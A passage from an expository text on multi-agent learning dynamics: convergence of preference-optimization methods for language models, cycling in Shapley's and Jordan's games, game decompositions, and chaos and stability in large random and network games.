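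This calculation is directly relevant to Direct Nash Optimization, a published method that Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In its ideal form, the method uses the MWU update: each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's win rate against the current policy. The theory guarantees convergence for an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The practical version keeps only one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover it.

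Under the theory, each ideal update also beats the policy before it, but this does not ensure overall progress. In the three-answer example, C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, so a model could beat its predecessor every round and still return to where it started.

The models did improve on the benchmark over three rounds. The win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. These are single runs, and GPT-4o provided the training feedback and was also the opponent and the judge. Even with a perfect judge, these results would not show whether the policy was near equilibrium, because a win rate against one fixed opponent does not measure how the policy would do against its best reply. Three rounds may also be too few to reveal a cycle, since a full cycle takes about 22 rounds in the three-answer example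 at a learning rate of 3.

Most methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium, which is again a quantal response equilibrium. The penalty works like exploration, except that it pulls towards the starting model instead of towards equal probabilities. It also has a similar drawback. If the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalised equilibrium is about 47% A, 17% B and 35% C. In 55% of comparisons, people would prefer a model that always answers C to this one.

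Chen and colleagues compare methods by whether the final policy, or only the average policy, approaches the equilibrium of the original game. They define the error $\delta$ as twice the amount by which the best reply's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%. For the penalised policy just described, $\delta$ is 0.10. The guarantees below hold up to logarithmic factors.

| Method | Steps to reach error δ | Policy covered |
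|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent (MWU is a special case) | 1/δ² | average |
| Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) | 1/δ² | average |
| ONPO, an optimistic method | 1/δ | average |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | 1/δ² | final |
| Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) | 1/δ | final |
| Optimistic MWU | log(1/δ) | final |

The last row is Chen and colleagues' own theorem, which needs no penalty and allows many equilibria. But it requires every possible answer to appear in some equilibrium. This is a strong assumption for a language model, since most of the texts it could produce are nonsense that would not appear in any equilibrium.

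Their experiments used random preference tables with 10 answers, and with 100 answers when a neural network represented the policy. Optimistic MWU did best in both settings. The penalised methods stopped improving at an error set by $\beta$, while SPPO, ONPO and MPO failed to converge. These three solve a smaller optimisation problem within each step, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the ten gradient steps they allowed for it were too few. They lacked the computing resources to test a real language model.

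Work from 2026 has not closed the gap between the average policy and the final policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents one of several descendants of *Self-play preference optimization*, in which the preference model may change during training. Its convergence theorem covers the average policy. *S-SPPO* (2026) runs three rounds and carries forward the checkpoint with the highest average win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by a preference model that also helps select the training pairs. Choosing a good checkpoint may well help, but the theorems about averaging do not cover it.

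Agents that learn competitive games by playing against themselves face the same difficulty. An agent that trains only against its newest copy may learn to counter that copy's style, then to counter the counter, and end up with a style that an early version could beat, even though each version wins more than half its games against the one before. Testing the agent against a range of older versions would reveal the problem, and training against a pool of them can reduce it. Training against a pool resembles fictitious play, which converges in two-player zero-sum games. But that result applies to the pool as a whole, and the newest agent may still be easy to beat.

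## Best replies that run in a circle

In matching pennies, whatever one player wins the other loses, but learners can also circle in games where they share some interests, provided their best replies form a loop. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964, which showed that fictitious play does not reach equilibrium in every game.

### Shapley's game

Suppose two clothing brands, an imitator and a trendsetter, each choose one of three colours. The colours form a ring in which 2 comes after 1, 3 after 2, and 1 after 3. The imitator earns 1 if both brands choose the same colour, and the trendsetter earns 1 if its colour comes right after the imitator's. All other payoffs are 0. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives these payoffs for Shapley's game.

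| | Trendsetter: 1 | Trendsetter: 2 | Trendsetter: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitator: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Imitator: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Imitator: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The brands are not pure opponents, because in three of the nine profiles both earn nothing. But they cannot agree on any of the other six. If both choose colour 1, the trendsetter does better with 2. The imitator then does better with 2 as well, which makes the trendsetter prefer 3, and so on:

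$$(1,1) \to (1,2) \to (2,2) \to (2,3) \to (3,3) \to (3,1) \to (1,1).$$

In the only equilibrium, both brands choose each colour a third of the time and earn ⅓ each.

Under fictitious play, each brand plays its best reply to how often the other has chosen each colour so far. If both start with colour 1 and keep their current colour whenever two colours tie, they follow the loop. They stay at its six profiles for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds on the first lap, and for 29, 44, 66, 98, 145 and 214 rounds on the second.

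The runs lengthen because a colour that has fallen behind must make up for more than one earlier run. Take the imitator's switch from 1 to 2 at the end of the run at $(1,2)$. When the imitator last dropped colour 2, that colour's record was level with colour 3's. Colour 3 then pulled ahead during the run at $(3,3)$. Colour 1 drew level with colour 3 during the run at $(3,1)$ and moved further ahead during the run at $(1,1)$. Colour 2 earned nothing in all that time, so it must make up for the runs at $(3,3)$ and $(1,1)$ together. Apart from a few rounds due to ties, the length $T_k$ of the $k$-th run is therefore

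$$T_k = T_{k-1} + T_{k-3}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ between the lengths of successive runs approaches about 1.47, the solution of $\rho^3 = \rho^2 + 1$. Each lap takes nearly ten times as long as the one before.

This is why even the time average fails to converge. However long the brands have played, the run that has just ended makes up about 32% of the whole history, so the recorded frequency of each colour keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at the equilibrium value of 33%. The length of the runs also makes the failure hard to notice. A run that ends at round 10,000 has lasted about 3,200 rounds, and anyone who looked at the choices during that run would conclude that the brands had settled.

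### Why loops of four are different

Matching pennies also has a loop of best replies, but with only four profiles. In continuous-time fictitious play, the next action only has to recover the payoff deficit built up during the previous run at one profile, so all runs have the same length. Unequal payoffs make the four runs differ in length, but a full lap still returns every payoff difference to its starting value. Laps therefore keep the same length, so each is a smaller share of the history than the last, and average play converges to the equilibrium.

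Krishna and Sjöström proved in 1998 that loops longer than four prevent convergence. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) restates their result as follows: if continuous-time fictitious play repeats such a loop in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, its time average does not converge. Ulrich Berger showed in 2005 that if one of the two players has only two actions, almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium or on a loop of four, so the average converges.

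A loop of four best replies is harmless to average play, but it can keep play itself from settling. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied a rule called *experience-weighted attraction* (EWA), which scores each action by its past payoffs, lets old payoffs fade, and plays actions with higher scores more often. They found that play does not converge when best replies form a loop and players learn fast enough. It then usually follows a limit cycle, and is sometimes chaotic even with two players and two actions each. Slow or very forgetful learners settle on playing both actions about equally often, which may be far from the equilibrium.

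### The same game under other rules

The replicator dynamic also leaves the equilibrium of Shapley's game. Write the imitator's probabilities as $\tfrac13 + \xi_i$ and the trendsetter's as $\tfrac13 + \zeta_i$. For small deviations,

$$\dot\xi_i \approx \tfrac13\,\zeta_i, \qquad \dot\zeta_i \approx \tfrac13\,\xi_{i-1}.$$

The imitator moves towards any colour the trendsetter overuses, and the trendsetter moves towards the colour after the one the imitator overuses. From almost every starting point, the deviations rotate and grow like $e^{t/6}$, doubling about every 4.2 units of time. For matching pennies, the same calculation gives a growth rate of exactly zero.

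Further out, the path passes close to the six pure profiles in turn and stays longer near each one. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite proofs that its time average approaches the *Shapley polygon*, the same closed figure that fictitious play approaches.

A few starting points do lead to equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes such cases, in which play cycles through the three profiles where both brands get a payoff of zero. Moving from one of these profiles to another changes both brands' colours, so the brands must always switch at the same moment.

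Exploration can keep play at the equilibrium. Under the smooth version of Q-learning described earlier, an exploration rate $T$ lowers the growth rate from $\tfrac16$ to $\tfrac16 - T$, so the equilibrium attracts nearby play once $T$ exceeds $\tfrac16$. As in plain matching pennies, exploration does not shift the equilibrium.

### Jordan's game

With three players, best replies can cycle through six combinations of actions even if each player has only two actions. An example is Jordan's 1993 game, which Hart and Mas-Colell used in their proof about uncoupled rules. Each player chooses A or B and earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player in a ring (1 from 2, 2 from 3, 3 from 1). At least two neighbours must match, so at least one player can always gain by switching.

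If everyone chooses the same action, all three earn 0. In the other six profiles exactly one player earns 0, and that player gains by switching. From $(A,A,B)$, player 1 switches, then player 3, then player 2, then each again in the same order:

$$AAB \to BAB \to BAA \to BBA \to ABA \to ABB \to AAB.$$

Player 1 switches only when player 2 has played A and B equally often. Between two of these switches, player 2 plays one action for two runs and the other for one, so the last run must be as long as the previous two together. Every player is in the same position, which gives

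$$T_k = T_{k-1} + T_{k-2}.$$

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers. Each run is about 1.62 times as long as the one before, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the previous lap. Each player's recorded frequency of A swings between 19% and 81%, while the equilibrium value is 50%.

### The preference graph

Both loops can be seen from the direction of the players' preferences, without calculating run lengths. The *preference graph* of a game has one point for each pure profile. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in one player's action and points to the one that player prefers, or both ways if the player is indifferent. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which the arrows lead from every profile to every other. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member if any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Every finite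 game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a path that follows the arrows can always be continued until it reaches a group it cannot leave.

In Jordan's game, the loop of six profiles is a sink equilibrium. Arrows lead into it from $AAA$ and $BBB$, and none lead out. In the table for Shapley's game, ties create a few arrows out of the loop. Shapley defined his game by strict inequalities, which rule out such ties. Subtracting a small amount from both payoffs in the three profiles outside the loop also removes the ties, and the loop becomes a sink equilibrium.

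Biggar and Papadimitriou use this graph to determine which loops are stable, meaning that play follows them from a whole region of starting points and has the same long-run limit throughout that region. They first study the *best-response dynamic*, in which each player's strategy moves steadily towards its current best reply:

$$\dot x_i \in BR_i(x) - x_i.$$

Best-response dynamics follow the same paths as continuous-time fictitious play, but at a different speed. They in effect give older rounds less and less weight, so in Shapley's game the runs of repeated actions stop getting longer and play approaches a limit cycle with a fixed period.

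Their test follows the payoff each action would have earned so far. Let $w$ list these totals for every player and action. While play stays at a profile $p$, each total grows at a constant rate, given by the list $u(p)$. The time until the next switch is the lag of the action about to take over, divided by the rate at which it is catching up. That time is a linear function of the totals, $c^{\top}w$, so at the moment of the switch the totals are

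$$w' = w + u(p)\,c^{\top}w = M w, \qquad M = I + u(p)\,c^{\top}.$$

Multiplying these matrices for all the arrows in the loop gives one matrix for a full lap. If the loop is stable, one eigenvalue of this matrix is real, greater than 1 and larger in size than all the others. The matching eigenvector, a set of totals that a lap multiplies by this eigenvalue, must also describe a path that follows the loop. The eigenvalue is the factor by which each lap lengthens, about 9.9 for Shapley's game and 17.9 for Jordan's. For a loop of four it is exactly 1, so disturbances do not die out, as in matching pennies, and the loop does not count as stable.

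They prove that a loop is stable under the best-response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. The replicator gives each action a probability that depends exponentially on its total payoff so far. As these totals grow, so do the gaps between them, and the action with the highest total gets nearly all the probability, which makes the replicator's path almost identical to the best-response path. The equivalence matters in practice because the replicator is smooth and always mixes, while the best-response dynamic jumps from one pure reply to another.

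Their third result is that a loop of more than four profiles is stable under both dynamics if it is a sink equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the payoff differences. Under the best-response dynamic, play can switch only along arrows, so it can't leave a loop with no arrows leading out. The harder part of the proof shows that the runs must then grow. A loop of four that is a sink equilibrium also attracts the replicator dynamic, but the players then circle an equilibrium as they do in matching pennies.

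The theorem covers continuous-time learning and sink equilibria that are single loops. Many games have larger sink equilibria with branching arrows, where play can be much less regular. The eigenvalue test is quick for a given loop, but Biggar and Papadimitriou do not know whether there is an efficient way to find a stable loop or to show that a game has none.

### Reading the danger off a payoff table

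A first check is to mark each player's best replies in the table. A cell where every player's payoff is marked is a pure equilibrium. If there is none, learners that use the replicator or a related rule have no point to settle at. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that the only stable resting points under such rules are *strict* equilibria, which are pure equilibria where each player would lose by switching.

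A second check shows whether the game has a potential. The usual guarantees concern an *exact* potential, a common function that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player switches. Dov Monderer and Shapley showed in 1996 that one exists exactly when the switching players' payoff changes sum to zero around every four-profile loop in which two players each switch and then switch back. This condition is necessary because the payoff changes equal the changes in the common function, which returns to its starting value at the end of the loop.

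When both players in matching pennies show heads, player 2 can raise its payoff from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails, player 2 gains 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same, which returns both players to heads. The game has no exact potential because the gains around this cycle sum to 8 rather than zero.

For comparison, take a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0.

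| Step | Who switches | Matching pennies | Who switches | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | +2 | Player 1 (to defect) | +2 |
| 2 | Player 1 | +2 | Player 2 (to defect) | +1 |
| 3 | Player 2 | +2 | Player 1 (to cooperate) | −1 |
| 4 | Player 1 | +2 | Player 2 (to cooperate) | −2 |
| **Sum** | | **8** | | **0** |

The prisoner's dilemma therefore has an exact potential, and learners settle. A sum of zero does not guarantee a good outcome, though, because they settle on mutual defection, which is worse for both players than cooperation.

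A sum other than zero doesn't prove that learners will circle either. If player 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma triple, the four changes become +6, +1, −3 and −2, which sum to 2. Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they settle as before. Learners are at risk of circling when every step in a loop is a gain, especially if no arrow leads out of it.

### Splitting a game into two parts

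The loop test gives a yes or no answer, but many games lie somewhere in between. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, showed that every finite game is the sum of three parts. In the *potential* part, all payoff changes are differences in the height of one common function. The *nonstrategic* part consists of payoffs that depend only on what the others do. A player cannot affect these by its own choice, so they do not change anyone's incentives. The rest is the *harmonic* part, in which the gains and losses from all possible single switches cancel at every profile:

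$$\sum_i \sum_{b} \big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every profile } a.$$

When both players show heads in matching pennies, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2, so these changes sum to zero. They also sum to zero in the other three cells, which makes the game purely harmonic.

For two players with equally many actions, the split of Shapley's game is easy to compute. First subtract the average payoff of ⅓ from every entry, which removes the nonstrategic part. The potential part then gives both players the average of their two payoffs, and the harmonic part gives each player half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. (Less symmetric games need a correction term.)

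| | Winner on the loop | Loser on the loop | Each player off the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic part | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Potential part | ⅙ | ⅙ | −⅓ |
| Harmonic part | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| **Payoff in Shapley's game** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

The harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors at half stakes, with one player's actions renamed. On its own, it would make learners orbit the equilibrium without being drawn in or pushed out. The potential part is a shared interest in avoiding the three profiles off the loop. At equilibrium, the brands land on those profiles a third of the time, so this shared interest makes the equilibrium unstable and pushes the brands towards the loop.

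Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved in *A geometric decomposition of finite games* that the replicator dynamic is recurrent in every harmonic game. This extends the earlier result on zero-sum games, because the two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Potential games are at the opposite end and have the strongest convergence guarantees. No comparable theorem covers all the games in between.

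Bichler and colleagues studied that middle ground experimentally. They define a game's *potentialness* as the size of its potential part divided by the combined size of both parts. It is 0 for matching pennies, 0.36 for Shapley's game, between 0 and 0.50 for Jordan's game, depending on its payoffs, and 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. They then ran a form of MWU with a slowly shrinking learning rate on random games of several sizes. The learners rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. These tests included only games with at least one strict equilibrium, so they measure how often learners reach an equilibrium when a strict one exists.

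The score can mislead when there is no such point. Suppose Shapley's game is changed so that the winner earns 5.5 and the loser 4.5 on the loop, while both still earn nothing off it. The potential part is now ten times as large and the harmonic part is unchanged, so potentialness is about 0.85. The players' interests are mostly aligned, but the best replies still run round the same six profiles. No arrow leaves these profiles, so the loop is stable by Biggar and Papadimitriou's theorem. The common interest makes the players stay on the loop but favours no profile on it, so even a small conflict over who wins keeps them moving.

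### How well loops predict failure

The theorem about sink equilibria applies to loops that play cannot leave. Most payoff tables of any size contain both loops and pure equilibria, and learners may end up at either. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2018; published in *Science Advances* in 2019), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer tested how far the loops alone predict what learners will do.

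They let two players take turns, each best-replying to the other's last action. This process must end at a pure equilibrium or in a loop. If the loops involve $C$ actions per player in total and there are $n_1$ pure equilibria, they predict that learning will fail to converge in a share

$$F = \frac{C}{C + n_1}$$

of cases. A game with one pure equilibrium and one loop that uses two actions per player has $F = \tfrac23$. The formula is a rough guess at how many starting points lead to loops, and it ignores all payoffs except the best replies.

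They drew 1,000 games with random payoffs and 20 actions per player. On each they ran six learning algorithms from 100 starting points:

- reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that paid better than they had come to expect
- fictitious play
- the replicator dynamic, in small discrete steps
- EWA
- EWA with noise, in which players learn from single sampled actions
- level-2 EWA, in which each player predicts the other's next strategy and replies to the prediction

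They then grouped the games by the number and length of their loops and compared each group's predicted and actual failure rates. The weighted $R^2$, which measures how closely the two rates vary together (1 is a perfect fit), was above 0.75 for all six algorithms. This is a strong result for a formula with no adjustable settings, given how much the algorithms differ in what the players know and how far ahead they plan.

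The prediction works for groups of games and much less well for single ones. In the same game, some algorithms often converged while others failed, and on average their convergence coincided about 60% of the time. Some games without any loops also failed to converge. One reason is that real learners respond to near-best replies. If one action has a payoff of 16 and another 15, a learner with a long memory or some randomness may choose the second, which can take play out of a loop or prevent it from reaching an equilibrium. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best reply's payoff with 1 and all others with 0, the near-ties disappeared and the fit became almost perfect for every algorithm except fictitious play.

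The formula also overestimates how often fictitious play fails, because the frequencies of its actions can converge to a mixed equilibrium, which the turn-taking process cannot reach. Like the turn-taking process, the replicator dynamic cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium in these games, and its failure rate was close to the prediction.

Learners that failed to converge usually did not follow the best-reply loops. Under EWA, their play was typically chaotic. Under the rules with unlimited memory, players mostly used one action for a while and then switched to another, with each period much longer than the last, as in Shapley's game. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that loops are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure, which prevents convergence. If so, removing one loop from a payoff table may not be enough to make learning converge.

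### When circling pays better than equilibrium

A loop that prevents convergence can still be good for the players. In Shapley's game, the two payoffs add up to 1 at every profile on the loop but only to ⅔ at equilibrium, because at equilibrium the brands sometimes land on profiles where both earn nothing. Under fictitious play, each brand's average payoff so far eventually moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of ⅓. But each brand earns nothing during every other run, and the runs keep getting longer.

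In Jordan's game, the payoffs total 2 on the loop and 1.5 at equilibrium. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2011 that this gap can be arbitrarily large in a family of such games under the replicator dynamic. A variant with unequal rewards shows how. Let a player who chooses B while its neighbour chooses A earn 9, and a player who chooses A while its neighbour chooses B earn 1. At equilibrium, each player chooses A only 10% of the time, because if A were more common, everyone would choose B. Each player then earns 0.9, for a total of 2.7. At each point on the loop, one player earns 9 and another earns 1, for a total of 10. If the reward of 9 becomes $M$, the total is $M+1$ on the loop but stays below 3 at equilibrium.

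Forcing such a system to converge could therefore make every agent worse off. But the loop is not always better than the equilibrium, and the players' incentives do not determine which is better. Suppose that in the variant with a reward of 9, each player also loses 12 whenever its neighbour chooses A. No player can avoid this loss by changing its own action, so under fictitious play or the replicator dynamic the agents learn exactly as before. Every profile on the loop has one or two players choosing A, so the loop now pays a total of −2 or −14, while the equilibrium pays −0.9. The loop is now the worse outcome, although its arrows and run lengths have not changed.

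## More players, more actions, more connections

Shapley's and Jordan's games are small enough to trace the loops by hand. But a game with three players and 20 actions per player has 24,000 payoffs, and one with ten players and ten actions per player has a hundred billion. For games this large, some researchers borrow a method from statistical physics. They draw a payoff table at random, keep it fixed while agents learn to play it, and repeat this with many tables. The results show what learning typically does in a large game, and how that depends on the number of players and how opposed their interests are.

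### Random payoff tables

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, used this method for two players with 50 actions each. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended it to any number of players $p$. Both draw the payoffs from a normal distribution. Payoffs at different profiles are unrelated, but at the same profile the payoffs of any two players have the correlation

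$$\frac{\Gamma}{p-1}.$$

The *competition parameter* $\Gamma$ runs from −1 to $p-1$. At −1 the players' payoffs always add up to zero, at 0 they are unrelated, and at $p-1$ they are identical.

The agents learn by a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), the rule that scores actions by their past payoffs. In each round, every player updates the score $Q_i(a)$ of each action and then chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the scores:

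$$Q_i^{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^t(a) + u_i(a, x_{-i}^t), \qquad x_i^t(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i^t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_i^t(b)}}.$$

The *memory loss* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old score that a player forgets each round. The *intensity of choice* $\beta$ sets how strongly a player favours actions with higher scores. Combining the two equations gives

$$x_i^{t+1}(a) \propto x_i^t(a)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta u_i(a, x_{-i}^t)}.$$

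The exponential factor is the MWU step with learning rate $\beta$. The power $1-\alpha$ pulls the strategy towards equal probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ the rule is MWU, and with $\alpha = 1$ the strategy depends only on the latest round.

When the steps are small, only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters, and the rule becomes the smooth version of Q-learning described earlier, with exploration rate $T = \alpha/\beta$. Forgetting therefore has the same effect as exploring. Suppose one action's reward is always 1 higher than another's. Its lead in score levels off at $1/\alpha$, so the player eventually chooses it $e^{\beta/\alpha}$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is about 1.6 times as often if $\alpha = 0.1$, but 148 times as often if $\alpha = 0.01$.

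### Settling, cycling and chaos

Galla and Farmer found that two players usually settle when their payoffs are strongly opposed and their memories are short. With long memories and less opposed payoffs, play follows limit cycles or becomes chaotic. In their most irregular example, an action would be very likely for a short time, and then its probability would drop to as low as $10^{-72}$.

Play can be most complex at an intermediate level of competition. Galla and Farmer estimated the dimension of the chaotic motion, roughly the number of independent ways in which the strategies vary. With long memories, it was highest at $\Gamma \approx -0.6$, between unrelated payoffs and a zero-sum game, and they could not explain why. The estimates are least certain where the dimension is highest, because they discarded runs whose estimate had not stabilised after a million steps, and few of the most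 complex runs met that condition.

Sanders and colleagues found a similar pattern with more players.

| Payoffs | Short memory (large α/β) | Long memory (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | one stable point | mostly chaos, with limit cycles near the boundary |
| Nearly unrelated (Γ near 0) | one stable point | limit cycles are common |
| Aligned (Γ well above 0) | one stable point | several stable points, and the start decides between them |

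The stable point is a Nash equilibrium only in the limit of no memory loss. Otherwise it is a quantal response equilibrium.

The main example from Sanders and colleagues has three players with 20 actions each, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\Gamma = -0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, play settled quickly. With longer memories, some games produced limit cycles, some low-dimensional chaos, and others high-dimensional chaos. In the high-dimensional case, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of $10^{20}$. The players' total payoff also changed in bursts separated by calm periods, which the researchers compare to volatility clustering in financial markets.

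Some play that looks chaotic eventually settles. In a game with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, the strategies moved irregularly for a long time and then suddenly settled. Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor repeated itself after 500,000 steps, so their count may include some runs that would have settled later.

### What an extra player does

Sanders and colleagues also calculated where the single stable point becomes unstable when each player has very many actions. The calculation is short for unrelated payoffs ($\Gamma = 0$). Let $m$ be the number of actions per player, and let $q$ be the average of $(m\,x(a))^2$ over a player's actions. This average equals 1 if the player uses all actions equally and rises as play becomes more uneven.

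At rest, the payoffs of a player's actions vary with variance $q^{p-1}$. The logarithm of an action's probability is its payoff divided by $T$, plus a constant, so the probabilities follow a lognormal distribution. The formula for the mean square of such a distribution gives

$$\ln q = \frac{q^{p-1}}{T^2}.$$

Now suppose that all the strategies shift slightly. Each of a player's $p-1$ opponents changes that player's payoffs a little. Because the payoffs are random, these changes are unrelated and their variances add up. The player responds by changing its own strategy, which disturbs the others in turn. One round of this feedback multiplies the variance of the disturbance by

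$$(p-1)\,\frac{q^{p-1}}{T^2}.$$

The disturbance dies out if this factor is below 1. Setting it to exactly 1 gives $\ln q = 1/(p-1)$, so $q^{p-1} = e$, and the boundary is

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

| Players | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest stable α/β at Γ = 0 | 1.65 | 2.33 | 3.30 | 4.95 | 16.4 |

For any fixed amount of forgetting, the stable point is lost once there are enough players. With $\alpha/\beta = 5$, it is lost at 11 players. Agents that forget this fast barely respond to their payoffs, since they choose an action that always pays 1 more only 1.22 times as often as the alternative. For opposed payoffs, Sanders and colleagues showed numerically that with many players the boundary approaches the same formula for every $\Gamma$ between −1 and 0.

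The simulations tested this only in small games, because the tables grow so quickly. They covered two players with 50 actions, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4, using 500 random starting points for each setting. The unstable region grew with each added player. The formula matched the two-player results well, but for five players it overestimated how much forgetting was needed.

The result also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. As players are added, Sanders and colleagues enlarge the payoffs in the table so that the payoff differences between a player's actions stay equally large on average when the others mix evenly. Without this adjustment, those differences would shrink as more opponents mixed their actions. If every payoff in the table instead has a standard deviation of 1, the boundary becomes $T = \sqrt{e(p-1)/m^{p-1}}$. With 20 actions each, that is about 0.37 for two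 players, 0.12 for three and 0.03 for four, so the exploration needed falls as players are added. Extra players therefore make learning less stable only if each player's choice still affects its own payoff about as much.

### Zero-sum games with three players

In two-player zero-sum games, Sanders and colleagues found chaos only as $\alpha/\beta$ approached zero. This fits the earlier results on matching pennies, where play orbits the equilibrium without exploration and even a little exploration makes it converge. With three or more players, zero-sum games were chaotic over a range of $\alpha/\beta$ values.

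When all payoffs add up to zero ($\Gamma = -1$), any two players' payoffs are less negatively correlated the more players there are. The correlation is −1 with two players, −0.5 with three and −0.1 with eleven.

Adding a third player can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum game. For example, Shapley's game becomes zero-sum if we add an accountant who has only one action and pays the two brands whatever they earn. The brands have the same incentives as before, so they still leave the equilibrium unless $T$ exceeds ⅙.

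Adding a third player also removes the conserved quantity that kept two-player learners on their orbits. That quantity depended on each player's equilibrium strategy earning a fixed amount whatever its one opponent did. With two opponents, the amount can change when both deviate at once.

As described earlier, learners with any positive exploration rate are still certain to settle when each player in a network plays a separate two-player zero-sum game against each neighbour, however many players there are.

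### Neighbours matter more than headcount

In the games of Sanders and colleagues, every player's action can affect every other player's payoff. Robots that communicate only with nearby robots, or firms that compete only with local rivals, are better described by a network of two-player games between neighbours. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, drew such games at random, with $\Gamma$ now the correlation between the payoffs of two connected agents. If every agent has $k$ neighbours, the stable point of smooth Q-learning is lost when

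$$\frac{1}{k} < \left\langle \frac{1}{\left(T/\bar x - k\,\Gamma\chi\right)^2} \right\rangle.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the probability of an action at the resting point, multiplied by the number of actions, and $\chi$ measures how strongly strategies respond to a small lasting change in payoffs. The angle brackets mean an average over actions and payoff tables, and $T$ is measured in rescaled units. The condition contains the number of neighbours but not the total number of agents.

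The same method as before gives the boundary at $\Gamma = 0$. In the original payoff units, with a standard deviation of 1, it is $T = \sqrt{ek/m}$, where each agent has $k$ neighbours and $m$ actions. With 50 actions, agents in a ring, who have two neighbours each, need an exploration rate of about 0.33 whether there are 15 of them or 15,000. If every agent is connected to every other, 15 agents need about 0.87 and 50 need about 1.63.

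The formula is exact only for infinitely many actions, so Hussain and Belardinelli tested its prediction in games with 50 actions. For each setting they drew 50 games, ran learning for 75,000 steps and checked whether the strategies were still changing in the last 10,000. Adding agents changed how much exploration was needed in fully connected networks but not in rings.

They also tested a network version of the rock-paper-scissors game in which Sato and colleagues had found chaos. With 50 agents, a ring settled at an exploration rate of about 0.3, while a fully connected network needed a much higher rate to settle. They checked the random games for repeating cycles as well. They do not claim that every run that neither settled nor repeated was chaotic, since some may only have been slow to converge.

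Averages over random tables do not guarantee anything about a particular network. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, provide such a guarantee. For two connected agents with payoff matrices $A$ and $B$, let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which the matrix $A + B^\top$ can stretch a vector. It is zero if their game is zero-sum and large if they share strong interests. With the largest $\sigma$ in the network and at most $k$ neighbours per agent, smooth Q-learning converges to a single point from every start if

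$$T > \tfrac12\,\sigma k.$$

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, outlines the proof. Exploration pulls any two joint strategies together with a strength of at least $T\sum_i |d_i|^2$, where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s strategies in the two. The games between neighbours can push them apart with a strength of at most $\tfrac12\sigma k\sum_i |d_i|^2$. If the pull is stronger, there can be only one resting point, and learning approaches it. In a network of zero-sum games, $\sigma$ is zero, so there is no push and any positive exploration rate is enough.

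When every connected pair of agents plays the same game, replacing $k$ with the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix gives a tighter bound. One variant of Shapley's game has $\sigma = 2$. In a *star* network, one central agent is connected to all the others, who are not connected to each other.

| Network | Exploration that guarantees convergence, 15 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
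| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 3.7 | 10 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 100 |

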